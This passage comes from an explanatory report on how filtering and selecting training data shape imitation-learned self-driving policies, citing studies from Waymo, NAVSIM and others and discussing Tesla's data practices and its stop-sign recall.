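The number of ambulance clips can stay high even when most of the useful ones are gone. Suppose that, in addition to the 500 drivers who crossed the red light, another 500 stayed at the line with the ambulance stuck behind them. They broke no rule, so the filter keeps all their clips. Filtering reduces the share of drivers who make way from half to 9% (50 of 550). The scenario is still well represented, but a policy trained on these clips now learns to stay put. Giving every ambulance clip more weight would reinforce that behavior.

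Selection can also keep clips in which the driver responds wrongly. A filter that checks whether drivers obey traffic lights and speed limits, but not school bus stop arms, will keep a clip of a driver going past a stopped school bus. Engineers would have to find such clips and remove or correct them.

Guo and colleagues found a related problem in a set of training labels for the NAVSIM benchmark. The labels record which of 16,384 candidate paths in each scene pass each of several checks, and a network learns from them to choose a path. When the human driver failed a check, the labelling software marked every candidate as passing it. This rule came from the benchmark's second version, where Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* so that the score wouldn't penalise justified exceptions, such as entering the oncoming lane to get round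 an obstacle. They warned that it could hide important failures, because human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

The rule erased the difference between passing and failing candidates in the training labels for 11,237 scenes, about 11% of the total. Most of these involved the lane-keeping check, which fails a path that stays more than half a metre from the centre of its route for two seconds. In a typical scene where the driver failed this check, 14,391 of the 16,384 candidates had also failed it before the rule changed their labels. All 11,237 scenes remained in the training set, so a count of retained scenes would have shown no loss.

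The trained network had a corresponding weakness. Guo and colleagues measured how often it ranked a path that kept to its lane above one that didn't, where guessing would give 50%. The median was 71% on test scenes affected by the rule and 98% on similar unaffected scenes. They then trained the network for another 300 steps with either the published labels or the original ones. The original labels raised the lane-keeping score by 2.5 to 3.5 points on scenes where the driver had failed a check, but by less than one point elsewhere. The benchmark's overall score did not distinguish the two versions.

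Restoring the original labels also made the network's plans less consistent from one moment to the next. Drifting from the centre of a lane is neither rare nor especially dangerous, but the experiment shows that changing the labels can alter what a network learns without a clear effect on its overall score.

### Would the policy generalise anyway?

Networks often handle situations that were not in their training data, so a missing scenario does not always lead to failure. Kieto reports that an early policy learned to follow the road in a simulated town from about seven minutes of driving. Around one run in ten ended in a collision, and the failures clustered where he had little data. He did not release the data from this stage, so nobody else can check it.

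Generalisation is most likely to work when the missing scenario calls for the same response as similar ones that remain, as with a school bus in an unusual colour. But a filter against violations removes the exceptions to a rule and keeps the examples that follow the rule. The clips closest to the missing ambulance scenario show drivers waiting at red lights. A policy that generalises from them will also wait, and it will wait more confidently the more consistent the remaining examples are.

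Pretraining could change this, because a pretrained model may already associate sirens with making way. But that knowledge may not affect its driving, and if the scenario is missing from the training data, the developer can't tell from the training loss whether it does. The developer can reasonably hope that the policy will cope, but has to test it.

### Rare objects in eleven public datasets

Embacher and colleagues counted the rare objects and scenes in eleven public datasets by hand. Annotators looked at 423,798 images and marked 90 rare classes, including firefighters, wheelchairs, animals, open car doors and emergency vehicles. The project took eight months and more than 7,000 hours of annotation, an average of over a minute per image.

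In the 344,966 images with public labels, each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250, and some appear in fewer than 50. Mostipak, in *The Long Tail of Autonomous Driving*, reports 32 labels for firefighters, 14 for donkeys and six for medical staff. She also counted 49 ambulance labels in the training and validation data of nuScenes, one of the eleven datasets, compared with 493,322 for cars. Several of the ambulance labels may mark the same vehicle at different moments.

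| Dataset | Images | Rare classes found, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| WildDash2 | 5,068 | 80 |
| KITTI | 14,999 | 47 |
| Cityscapes | 24,998 | 75 |
| nuScenes, front and rear cameras | 80,314 | 56 |
| BDD100K | 100,000 | 80 |
| Mapillary Sign | 105,830 | 90 |

Dataset size explains only part of the difference. WildDash2 contains as many of the rare classes as BDD100K, with about a twentieth of the images. Mapillary Sign is the only one of the eleven datasets with all 90 classes.

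A class can still be present but have too few examples to learn from. The audit also uses its own fixed list of classes, which doesn't include school buses. It covers single images, so it can count ambulances but not drivers making way for them. Since it covers only what the datasets' makers published, it can't show whether a class was rare on the road or disappeared during selection.

Automatic search would take far less than 7,000 hours of work, but it misses most of what the annotators found. If 100 images contain a certain object, the top 100 results from the best system Embacher and colleagues tested would include about 18 of them on average. Rare classes were generally harder to find than common ones. A developer who uses such a system to count scenarios before and after curation may therefore undercount the rare ones, which matter most.

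### Checking what selection discarded

To calculate a retention rate, developers need to count what they removed as well as what they kept. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) reports that one of its selection steps kept 196,317 scenes and excluded 8,514, and gives a count for each reason. The largest group, 4,215 scenes, had route conflicts, and 180 had tracking failures. These counts are more informative than an overall rate of 96%, but readers still can't tell from them what was happening in the excluded scenes. A route conflict could be a mapping error or a driver going round a crash.

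Counting the examples of each scenario before and after each filter would show what share the filter kept. Foretellix gives an example of such a count for cars following another vehicle, grouped by the speed of each vehicle. There are 190 cases with both vehicles below 5 miles an hour, but groups at speeds above 30 rarely have more than 15 cases and often have none. This method would cover only scenarios that someone had defined.

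A reviewer can check a random sample of discarded clips without first defining what to look for. In the ambulance example, the filter discards 200,000 clips, of which 450 show drivers making way. That is one in 444, compared with one in 20,000 in the original data. A reviewer who looked at about 1,300 discarded clips would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At a minute per clip, this would take about 22 hours. For the same chance in the unfiltered data, the reviewer would have to watch about 60,000 clips, which would take 1,000 hours. But the reviewer would also have to recognise that the driver had done the right thing, and could easily dismiss a single example as an oddity.

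Discarded clips can also supply test cases. A random test set of 100,000 clips from the unfiltered data would contain only about five of these ambulance encounters, too few to measure a failure rate. Once a reviewer has spotted the problem, engineers can search the discarded clips for the other 449 and set some aside for testing. These clips would still include only encounters that the cars had recorded and uploaded. To find what the triggers missed, the developer would need another source, such as crash reports or a few cars that record everything.

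## Experiments that change which data are used

Training the same network on different selections of data and comparing the results is the most direct way to find out how selection affects a policy. Most scaling studies don't do this. Naumann and colleagues, for example, kept the mix of driving conditions the same at every dataset size and did not look for the most informative data. Other researchers have kept the amount of data fixed and changed the mix, added examples that no car recorded, or left out a scenario.

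### Adding clips of two rare manoeuvres

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) used about 4 million short demonstrations of real driving, some 30,000 hours in all, sorted into 23 scenario types. Their network used camera and lidar (laser scanner) data to predict the car's path for the next six seconds.

Zheng and colleagues first varied only the volume of training data. In open-loop tests, the average path error fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.188, so doubling the data reduced it by about 12%. They also let the policies drive in simulated reconstructions of 100 recorded scenes. Scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising with more data. Scores for safety and comfort rose quickly at first, but their growth slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues conclude that closed-loop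 performance does not follow a power law. Naumann and colleagues' description of the study matches this conclusion, but Baniodeh and colleagues' description does not.

The slowdown led the researchers to examine the mix of demonstrations. They kept the total at 2 million and increased the number of clips of two scenarios that the network handled badly. Judging by their labels, one is a lane change on the way down to a side road, and the other is joining the main carriageway of a highway from a side road.

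| Scenario | Clips in training | Average path error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change towards a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 | |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 | −10% |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 | −33% |
| Joining a highway from a side road | 643 | 0.786 | |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 | −17% |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 | −25% |

Initially, only about one clip in 3,100 showed a car joining a highway from a side road. Adding 1,926 more of these clips, less than 0.1% of the training set, cut the error in that scenario by a quarter. Getting that many by adding clips at random would have required about 6 million clips.

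The experiment doesn't quite support Jeon and colleagues' claim that adding rare scenarios works better than adding random ones, because no network in the comparison received random additions. Six million random demonstrations would have been far more expensive, but they would also have improved the policy in other situations. The total number of clips stayed constant, so the new clips replaced others. Zheng and colleagues list errors only for the two scenarios that gained clips, so any increase in errors on the rest is unknown, though it was probably small.

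The error is also an open-loop measure, and both scenarios are ordinary manoeuvres that are scarce in the data. The experiment shows that a few thousand well-chosen clips can change what a network predicts in a scenario, but it does not show that the car would join a highway more safely.

### Training on the easiest or the hardest tenth

*Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues at Waymo, 2022) compares selections of training data in closed loop. The full dataset contained more than 14,000 hours of driving, cut into over 5 million ten-second segments. In a random sample, the recording car was the only road user moving in about half the segments. Another quarter included other moving road users, but not necessarily close enough to affect the car.

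The researchers ranked the segments by difficulty using Waymo's records of simulations in which planning software under development had driven through recorded scenes. A small network learned to predict, from a segment's road layout and traffic, whether such software would cause a collision or near miss. The researchers used its scores to divide the training data into ten equal groups. They then trained the same kind of policy on different selections of the data, ten times per selection, and tested it on 20,000 randomly chosen segments.

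| Training data | Collided | Left the route | Left the road | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.46% | 1.38% | 0.73% | 3.33% |
| A random tenth | 1.50% | 1.34% | 0.67% | 3.28% |
| The easiest tenth | 4.15% | 1.14% | 0.98% | 5.91% |
| The hardest tenth | 1.23% | 1.33% | 0.74% | 3.10% |
| A tenth, with growing emphasis on difficult segments | 1.25% | 1.19% | 0.74% | 2.92% |

A policy trained on a random tenth of the data performed as well as one trained on all of it. The training schedule may partly explain this. Every policy trained for 200,000 steps, so the one with the full set saw each segment about a tenth as often, and it might have performed better with longer training.

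Training on only the easiest tenth of the segments nearly tripled the collision rate and produced the policy that crashed most. This policy also followed its route best, so it would have been chosen if route-following were the only measure. It probably did well on that measure because easy segments include many empty roads, where the route is the only thing to learn.

Training on only the hardest tenth also had drawbacks. That policy covered 78% of the distance that the human driver did, compared with 81% for the policy trained on everything, and on easy segments it matched or did worse than a policy trained on a random tenth. It had fewer collisions than the policy trained on everything, but the difference is less than two standard errors, so chance could explain some of it. The best overall result came from a policy trained on an even mix at first and then gradually on more difficult segments.

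The network that scores difficulty learned only from collisions and near misses, so its scores can miss other driving errors. Planning software that drives past a stopped school bus usually hits nothing, so the network could rate that segment as easy. A developer who kept only the hardest tenth of segments could then discard many of those with school buses. Bronstein and colleagues say that adding traffic violations to the network's training would make the score more comprehensive.

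### Rare objects and hard ones

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022), another Waymo study, examined whether developers should look for difficult examples at all. It concerns a perception model that detects vehicles in lidar data and draws a three-dimensional box around each one.

A detector can fail on an object because its training data contain too few similar objects, or because the sensor data are ambiguous. Jiang and colleagues call the first kind of object rare and the second hard. A distant car mostly hidden behind a wall may return only a few laser points, and training on more such cars won't make the next one much clearer. A flatbed trailer a few metres away is clearly visible, so a detector that misses it probably needs more trailers in its training data.

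The researchers tried two ways of finding rare objects. The first uses the list of numbers that the detector produces internally to describe each object. A separate model learns how densely objects cluster by these numbers, and an object counts as rare if few others have similar numbers. The other method trains five detectors and looks for objects on which they disagree. It then discards any object more than 50 metres away or with 200 or fewer laser points, because these are probably hard to detect rather than rare.

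To test the methods, the researchers started with human labels for a tenth of Waymo's public dataset and hid the labels for the rest. Each method then chose about 3% of the remaining vehicles for human labelling, while software labelled the others. Vehicles longer than seven metres, less than 4% of the total, served as a known rare group.

Large vehicles made up 2.6% of a random selection. Selecting the objects on which the detectors disagreed raised the share of large vehicles to 13.7%, and then discarding the hard ones raised it to 24.6%. With the density method, it reached 30.6%.

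The effect on the detector was large but mostly limited to rare vehicles. With software labels for nine-tenths of the data, the detector did as well on common vehicles as one trained entirely on human labels. On large vehicles, its average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, was 43.6%, compared with 60.2% for the detector trained on human labels. An average over all vehicles would have hidden most of this gap. Human labels for the chosen 3% raised average precision on large vehicles to about 57%, and labels for 6% closed the gap.

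Choosing vehicles that the detector had got wrong did not help, because this favoured hard examples. Choosing vehicles by size helped with large vehicles but not with ordinary ones.

Bronstein and colleagues found difficulty useful, but they measured it differently. Their score came from simulated collisions, so it probably favoured scenes with close interactions between road users, from which a policy can learn a lot. The score would not single out a vehicle merely because the vehicle was hard to see.

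The density method evaluates one object at a time, so it would miss unusual combinations of familiar objects. Several of the rarest objects it found were labelling mistakes, so people still have to check the results.

### Choosing clips for a driving policy

*Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested several data selection methods on a policy that plans a path from sensor data. One experiment started with 1,000 ten-second clips from OpenScene, a large public dataset, and added more from a pool of about 31,500. Another started with 460 clips from the NAVSIM benchmark's training set, which its makers had already filtered, and added more from the other 4,141.

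They scored each policy out of 100 on the benchmark's test scenes. The score combines nine measures, including collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and progress.

| How the researchers chose the extra clips | OpenScene, 4,000 added | NAVSIM, 1,600 added |
|---|---|---|
| No extra clips | 72.0 | 84.0 |
| At random | 80.4 | 88.6 |
| Where the policy was least certain | 73.5 | 87.8 |
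| For variety | 83.6 | 89.3 |
| By weighting cities (Chameleon) | 82.9 | 89.5 |
| By expected gain (MOSAIC) | 84.3 | 90.2 |

Choosing the clips on which the policy was least certain did worse than choosing at random. On OpenScene, 4,000 such clips improved the score by 1.5 points, while random clips improved it by 8.4. This may be because the uncertain clips were hard rather than rare. A policy is uncertain wherever several paths are equally good, and training on more clips will not teach it which one to take.

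MOSAIC, the researchers' own method, groups the clips, in this case by city, and runs small trials to measure how much each group's clips improve the score. For each group, it fits the curve a(1 − e^(−n/τ)), where n is the number of clips added, a is the largest gain the group can give, and τ sets how quickly the gain levels off. It then picks clips one at a time, each from the group with the largest predicted gain from one more clip. On OpenScene, MOSAIC needed less than a fifth as many clips as random selection to reach the same score.

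On the NAVSIM data, MOSAIC beat random selection by 1.6 points instead of 3.9. This is unsurprising, because the earlier filtering had already removed many of the uneventful clips.

Almost all of the first few hundred clips MOSAIC selected came from Boston and Singapore, and very few came from Pittsburgh or Las Vegas. It later used every Pittsburgh clip, but it began drawing substantially on Las Vegas only after about 2,500 selections, when clips from the other cities could add little more to the score. This order was reasonable for improving the score, but with a budget of 250 clips, the added data would have included almost no examples of a scenario found only in Las Vegas.

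MOSAIC also counts a clip as useful only if it improves the score. The test scenes had passed through the same NAVSIM filters that may remove correct behaviour around school buses. If a scenario is missing from those scenes, selecting clips of it does not directly improve the score.

### How much data can go

Three other studies tried to discard as much data as possible without harming the policy. *Diversity Without Labels* (2026) repeatedly selected the clip that differed most from those already chosen, based on the camera images, the car's motion and its position on the map. A policy trained on half the NAVSIM data did nearly as well as one trained on all of it. In *Are All Data Necessary?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed up to 40% of nuPlan without reducing closed-loop performance. *Active Learning from Scene Embeddings for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that training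 on 30% of the nuScenes training data gave results close to those from the full dataset.

Together with the Waymo result for a random tenth, these studies are good evidence that driving data is repetitive. They provide much less evidence about rare scenarios, because losing one would barely change the overall results they report.

The way a method selects clips also affects which scenarios risk being left out. Choosing clips whose descriptions are far apart should favour unusual scenes, provided the descriptions capture what makes them unusual. Liu and colleagues' method tries to preserve the overall distribution of the car's paths, but it could keep the right number of stationary clips without keeping any that show a car waiting for a school bus.

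### What more recordings did not supply

Adding more of the same driving can make a policy worse. Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by an automated expert in a simulated town, then tested them at different traffic levels in that town and in a new one. The policy trained on 10 hours did best in most of the tests, particularly in dense traffic and in new conditions.

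One reason was what they call the inertia problem. In the recordings, a car that has stopped is almost always still stopped a moment later. The policies learned to use the car's lack of speed as a cue to stay still, and in some test runs the car never set off again. The share of such runs rose with the amount of training data. Making the network also predict the car's speed from the camera image reduced the problem but did not remove it.

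All the data came from one small town with 2.9 kilometres of road, so the larger datasets added many hours but few new kinds of situation. The policies reacted better to vehicles of common models and colours than to less common ones. Codevilla and colleagues may have reduced the variety further when they cut more than 400 recorded hours to 100, using simple rules to remove simulation faults, duplicates and "edge cases".

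The year before, Bansal and colleagues had tried to create examples that their recordings lacked by altering recorded paths. They moved the midpoint of a path sideways or lengthways by up to half a metre and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They then drew a smooth path from the new position back to the original destination. The network could learn from these paths how to return to its lane, although no driver had demonstrated it. Some altered paths hit other vehicles or left the road, and extra terms in the loss function penalised the network for doing the same.

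They added these changes in stages and tested each version in closed-loop simulation, with 20 variations of each situation. When the car started out of position on a curve, the policy trained only on recordings never recovered. Policies trained with altered paths recovered in at least half the variations, and those that also put less weight on imitation recovered in all of them.

Altered paths helped, but getting the car round a parked vehicle also required changes to the training objective. The car still hit the vehicle about half the time after the researchers added the penalties. The collision rate fell to 10% only when they also ignored the recorded driver's actions in a random half of the training examples, where the network learned from the penalties alone.

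The policy trained only on recordings had lower error in open-loop tests, although it drove much worse. If Bansal and colleagues had compared their training sets by path error alone, they would have rejected the better set.

### Removing a named scenario

Zheng and colleagues removed two of their 23 scenario types from a large driving dataset and measured the effect, though only in open loop. In one type, a car on a highway steers slightly to the side to pass an obstacle, and in the other, a car waits to make a turn. They trained networks on 50,000, 700,000 and 2 million demonstrations of the other 21 types, then tested them on the two missing ones. They filtered the test clips strictly to exclude any that also belonged to a type in the training set.

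With 50,000 demonstrations, the networks made larger errors on the missing scenarios than on similar ones they had trained on. The gap narrowed quickly as the data grew. With enough data, the error for passing an obstacle on a highway was lower than for some scenarios in the training set. Zheng and colleagues think the network combined what it had learned from driving fast and from steering round obstacles at low speed. Similarly, it could have learned to wait for a turn by combining what it had learned from turning and from queuing at red lights.

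This is encouraging evidence that a policy can handle some situations missing from its training data. But the researchers don't give the error of a network that had trained on the two scenarios. They compare the two networks only through pictures of a few planned paths, so we don't know how much the deletion changed the error. A scenario can also have a lower error than its neighbours simply because it is easier to predict.

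The two scenarios were also favourable cases, because the right response combines familiar actions that were still in the remaining data. Making way for an ambulance at a red light, by contrast, is an exception to a rule, and none of these studies removed such an exception from the training data and then let the policy drive.

Some researchers remove scenarios for practical reasons without testing the effect. When Jeon and colleagues left out traffic lights and overpasses, their dataset shrank from over 400,000 scenes to about 90,000. Bansal and colleagues removed long periods in which the car was stationary. They also removed highway driving because their network's perception range was too short.

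### A stronger deletion experiment

A stronger test would compare policies that differ only in how many clips of a scenario they trained on. It could work as follows for the ambulance example.

1. Researchers find every clip of a driver crossing a red light to make way for an ambulance. If the dataset has 500 such clips and the search misses 50, the "deleted" version will still contain a tenth of them.
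2. They build versions of the training set that keep all the clips, a tenth, a hundredth and none. Other clips from the same towns and times of day replace the missing ones, so that the volume stays the same.
3. They train the same network several times on each version, starting from different random values. Codevilla and colleagues found that success rates in traffic could vary by up to 42% between runs on the same data, so a single run could easily mislead.
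4. They let every policy drive in simulated reconstructions of ambulance encounters that were not in the training data. They also test it in the same scenes without the ambulance, since a policy that ignores all red lights would otherwise pass.
5. They compare the failure rate in those scenes with the overall score that the developer normally uses.

The test needs many more scenes than usual. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% failure rate from a 20% one, researchers would need about 75 independent scenes for each policy. The closed-loop test by Zheng and colleagues had 100 scenes across all 23 scenario types, or about four per type.

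If policies trained without the clips drove as well as the others, omitting the scenario would matter little, at least for that network. If they failed often but keeping a hundredth of the clips prevented this, developers could focus on making sure no filter removed a scenario completely. If the policies trained without the clips failed often but their overall score stayed the same, developers could not rely on that score to detect harmful filtering.

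The researchers should repeat the test with a scenario that calls for the usual response, such as stopping for a school bus in an unusual colour. If the type of response matters as much as it seems to, deleting clips of that scenario should do much less harm. They should also compare a network that starts from random values with a pretrained one, which may already have learned something about ambulances.

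The computing power needed is a serious obstacle. Testing one scenario with four versions of the training set and five runs of each would take 20 training runs, and Zheng and colleagues used 512 high-end processors to train on 2 million demonstrations. They needed only 64 for 50,000 demonstrations, but their results suggest that a small dataset could exaggerate the damage from deleting examples, because their networks filled the gaps better as the data grew. A simulator would make deletion easier, since its programmers decide whether an ambulance ever appears, but the results might not carry over to real recordings.

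## What developers disclose about volume and selection

The companies with the largest fleets publish few experiments on the data behind their own products. Outsiders learn about that data from interviews, blog posts, patents, recall filings and former employees. Most of the statements come from companies with a commercial interest, and each company tends to favour the kind of data it already has.

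### Ten billion miles

Tesla's main advantage is its customer fleet. In January 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because "reality has a super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) reports that the chip company NVIDIA had just presented Alpamayo, a set of AI models and tools for self-driving cars, and that Tesla's supporters were arguing that NVIDIA was far behind on real-world training. Musk also said that NVIDIA was doing exactly what Tesla did and would find it "easy to get to 99%" but "super hard to solve the long tail", according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Shrugs Off Nvidia's Alpamayo Hype, Says Tesla Is Already There*.

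Tesla's customers had by then driven about 7 billion miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD), according to Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026). They passed 10 billion in spring 2026, adding about 29 million a day. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) reports that Musk had meanwhile delayed unsupervised driving in customers' cars until the last quarter of the year at the earliest. The delay is consistent with his claim, which was only that 10 billion miles were necessary. But he didn't explain how he arrived at that figure, so nobody can check whether 5 billion would have been enough or whether 50 billion will be.

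Electrek accuses Musk of changing his target, because he had earlier said 6 billion miles. Musk gave that figure in Tesla's 2016 *Master Plan, Part Deux*, but as the distance he expected Tesla to need for worldwide regulatory approval. If Electrek means this statement, the two figures don't conflict, because the earlier one is about regulatory approval and the later one is about training.

Tesla's total of 10 billion miles is the distance driven with FSD switched on, which is different from the amount of driving in its training data. Imitation learning needs examples of people driving well, which the total leaves out, and a policy learns little from copying its own uneventful driving. Only about 3.7 billion of the miles were in cities, according to Carscoops. Drivers also choose when to switch the software on, and many avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic. The total may therefore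 include relatively few difficult situations, although Tesla can also record them while a person is driving.

In August 2023 Musk said that data quality was very important and that large amounts of mediocre data do not improve driving (Kothari, 2023, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive*). This is consistent with wanting 10 billion miles if the purpose of a large fleet is to give Tesla more data to choose from. Musk considers only a tiny share of the miles useful for training, so much depends on how Tesla selects them.

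### Waymo, Mobileye and an outside critic

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says in the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) that its large models benefit from the same scaling laws as language models. But he considers it "impossible to find every edge case on the road", so Waymo also looks for them in simulation.

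His last lesson is that nothing can replace miles driven without a person at the wheel, because human supervision can "unconsciously smooth over" new situations. A supervising driver might brake as soon as a school bus slows down, and the recording would then not show what the software would have done when the stop arm came out. This problem matters more for testing a policy than for collecting examples of good driving.

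In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai said that purely end-to-end systems, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, did not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Neither the interview nor his essay gives results to check this claim against. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favor Waymo because of its head start.

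Mobileye holds that scaling is necessary but not sufficient. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list searching a large fleet's recordings for rare events among the techniques that improve on pure scaling, because it concentrates training on informative scenes. Tesla does this too, so the two companies are closer than the slogans suggest. Mobileye goes further and claims that the long tail is "enumerable once you have the right semantic tools", and it says it has built those tools.

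The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, thinks the opposite. He wrote in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven't Earned Their Stripes* (2023) that nobody can list all the strange things that happen on the road, and that "there's always something new" however much data a system trains on. In a 2016 interview, he gave the example of a parade. People who have seen few parades can still work out that there is a crowd ahead and that they should wait. A system that relies on similarity to its training data may not do this if the crowd doesn't look like the pedestrians in that data.

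Marcus wrote days after California allowed Cruise and Waymo to run robotaxis around the clock across San Francisco. One of his examples was a driverless car that had already got stuck in concrete. Another was an incident in which ten cars stalled after losing contact with their operators. This is weaker evidence, because more training data would not have restored the connection.

He called expanding without a solution to edge cases "insane". Waymo has since expanded and reports hundreds of millions of driverless miles, so unsolved edge cases did not prevent a large service. His narrower claim, that something new always turns up, may still be right. Mobileye would need evidence that its list of scenarios eventually stops growing to show that rare situations can all be listed, and the examples in its essay don't provide that evidence.

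### Teaching a car to stop at a stop sign

Musk made his remark about mediocre data during a live-streamed drive through Palo Alto with Ashok Elluswamy. They were testing version 12 of FSD, which Tesla had trained on videos of human driving. Musk said that version 11 had more than 300,000 lines of hand-written control code, and that version 12 had almost none and no line for stopping at a stop sign.

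At one junction the car slowed for a stop sign but drove over the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy said that in Tesla's data only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. According to Kothari, Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. Either that training had not fully worked or the version in the car didn't yet include it.

The 0.5% figure comes from Tesla alone, and it depends on what counts as stopping. A strict definition would exclude a car that slows to half a mile an hour, though most passengers would say it had stopped. If the figure is roughly right, more data can't solve the problem, because the proportion of full stops would stay the same. In 100,000 recordings of cars approaching stop signs, about 500 would show a full stop, and in ten million, about 50,000 would. A policy trained on the larger set would learn more confidently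 to roll through stop signs.

Collecting more data had worked for recognizing stop signs, a different part of the same task. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, Tesla had used its fleet to gather tens of thousands of new examples to improve this recognition. A picture of a stop sign is useful for training recognition no matter what the driver does next, but recordings of how drivers respond to the sign mostly show the wrong response.

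Engineers could correct the behaviour by giving the full stops more weight, but each would have to count nearly 20,000 times for stops to make up 99% of the weighted examples. They could also discard the recordings in which the car kept rolling, alter the recorded paths so that the car stops at the line, or penalise the policy for failing to stop. Tesla has not said which method it used.

If it discarded the rolling stops, the 500 remaining clips would probably not be typical. Many of the drivers in them may have stopped only because another car or a pedestrian was crossing. A policy trained on these clips could learn to stop for crossing traffic but still ignore the sign at an empty junction. Engineers would have to check that the remaining clips also include full stops at empty junctions.

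The filter would also remove clips of drivers who were right not to stop. A police officer may be waving traffic through, a driver may need to clear the junction for an ambulance, or a car that stops on an icy hill may be unable to start again. If 200 of the 100,000 clips showed an officer waving cars through, the filter would discard nearly all of them because the drivers kept moving. This loss would be hard to notice because the filter is meant to remove 99.5% of all clips, just as the loss in the earlier example of the ambulance at a red light was hard to notice when 98% were kept. Engineers could prevent it by checking for officers, emergency vehicles and ice before discarding a clip, but they would have to think of these exceptions first.

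### The earlier recall

Tesla's cars had rolled through stop signs before, for a different reason. In October 2020 the company released a "rolling stop" function to a limited group of customers testing FSD. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which carries Tesla's own account, lists seven conditions that all had to be met:

1. The function was switched on in the car's FSD settings.
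2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where traffic from every direction has to stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 miles an hour.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 miles an hour or less.

The car was supposed to stop completely if any condition failed. Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and, the day after the second meeting, decided to recall the software. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla said it knew of no collisions or injuries linked to the function. Musk said that there were no safety issues and that the car had simply slowed to about 2 miles an hour before continuing, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022), but the filing allowed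 nearly three times that speed.

The two cases look the same to a bystander, but they need different fixes. Engineers had designed the rolling stop, so they could disable it with a software update. Version 12 learned the same behaviour by imitating drivers, so there was no function to switch off, and the behaviour was not governed by seven explicit conditions. A policy that copies drivers may roll through more slowly when a pedestrian is near, but only if it has learned that pattern from the recordings, and engineers have to test whether it has.

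Musk did not mention the recall in the remarks Kothari reports, but it probably explains why he knew the regulators' view. Regulators could object to this behaviour because it was common and easy to see. They would be much less likely to notice a filter that quietly removes a rare exception.

### How Tesla chooses its clips

Tesla was already filtering for good driving when it began work on version 12, according to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk quoted in Greenspun (2023). By early 2023 the project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. An engineer named Shroff said Tesla used human driving only when people had "handled a situation well". Human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do".

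Unlike a filter that measures smoothness, human graders can see that a driver braked hard to avoid a child and give the clip a high grade. But Musk gave them a passenger's standard, and a passenger may well give five stars to someone who rolls gently through an empty junction. This kind of grading could therefore keep the behaviour that regulators later wanted Tesla to remove. It is also hard to do on a large scale. At the 36 frames a second that Kothari gives for Tesla's cameras, 10 million consecutive frames from one camera would be only about 77 hours of footage.

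*How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, by codecompass00, quotes Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, as saying that datasets need to be "large, diverse and clean" and that developers should look for rare scenarios because networks typically struggle with them. Diversity and cleanliness can conflict, since some of the most unusual recordings also look the most like mistakes.

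The trigger classifiers in Tesla's patent are meant to find rare examples, and can be limited to, for instance, certain types of vehicle or cars that have been driving for a certain time. The car can send other information with the images, such as the road type, the time of day, its speed and steering, and the time since it last sent a recording. Tesla could in principle use this information to work out where and when its triggers fire too rarely. Karpathy says the collected images can supply validation examples as well as training examples. If they are used for both, any school bus that a trigger misses will be missing from both sets.

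Who was driving may also have affected which clips got attention. In July 2024 Business Insider published interviews with more than a dozen current and former Tesla employees, all but one of them anonymous. According to Electrek's (2024) summary of the report, staff meticulously examined images and clips from Musk's own cars and gave "VIP" treatment to data from well-known drivers such as YouTubers. The software may therefore work better on the routes these people take. If so, their videos would give viewers too favourable an impression of how it drives elsewhere.

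### What former Tesla labellers described

A Reuters investigation from May 2026 gives the most detailed account of how Tesla handles its recordings. Reuters interviewed nine former data labellers and a former self-driving engineer. Labellers annotated examples of good and bad driving, passed problems on to engineers, and could see only the clips assigned to them.

| Kind of recording | What happened to it | Who described this |
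|---|---|---|
| Near misses with pedestrians | A team in Palo Alto reviewed them with special permissions; some clips reached other teams | Three former employees |
| School buses | Specific teams worked on recognising them | Five |
| Failures in news reports or on social media | Managers often started new projects in response | Four |
| Speeding | Labellers saw it regularly, but engineers and others above them treated it as a low priority | Five |
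| Animals hit without braking | Labellers saw several videos; the article mentions no dedicated team | Three |
| Routes for public events and launches | Staff worked long hours on mapping and on training for specific hazards | Four |

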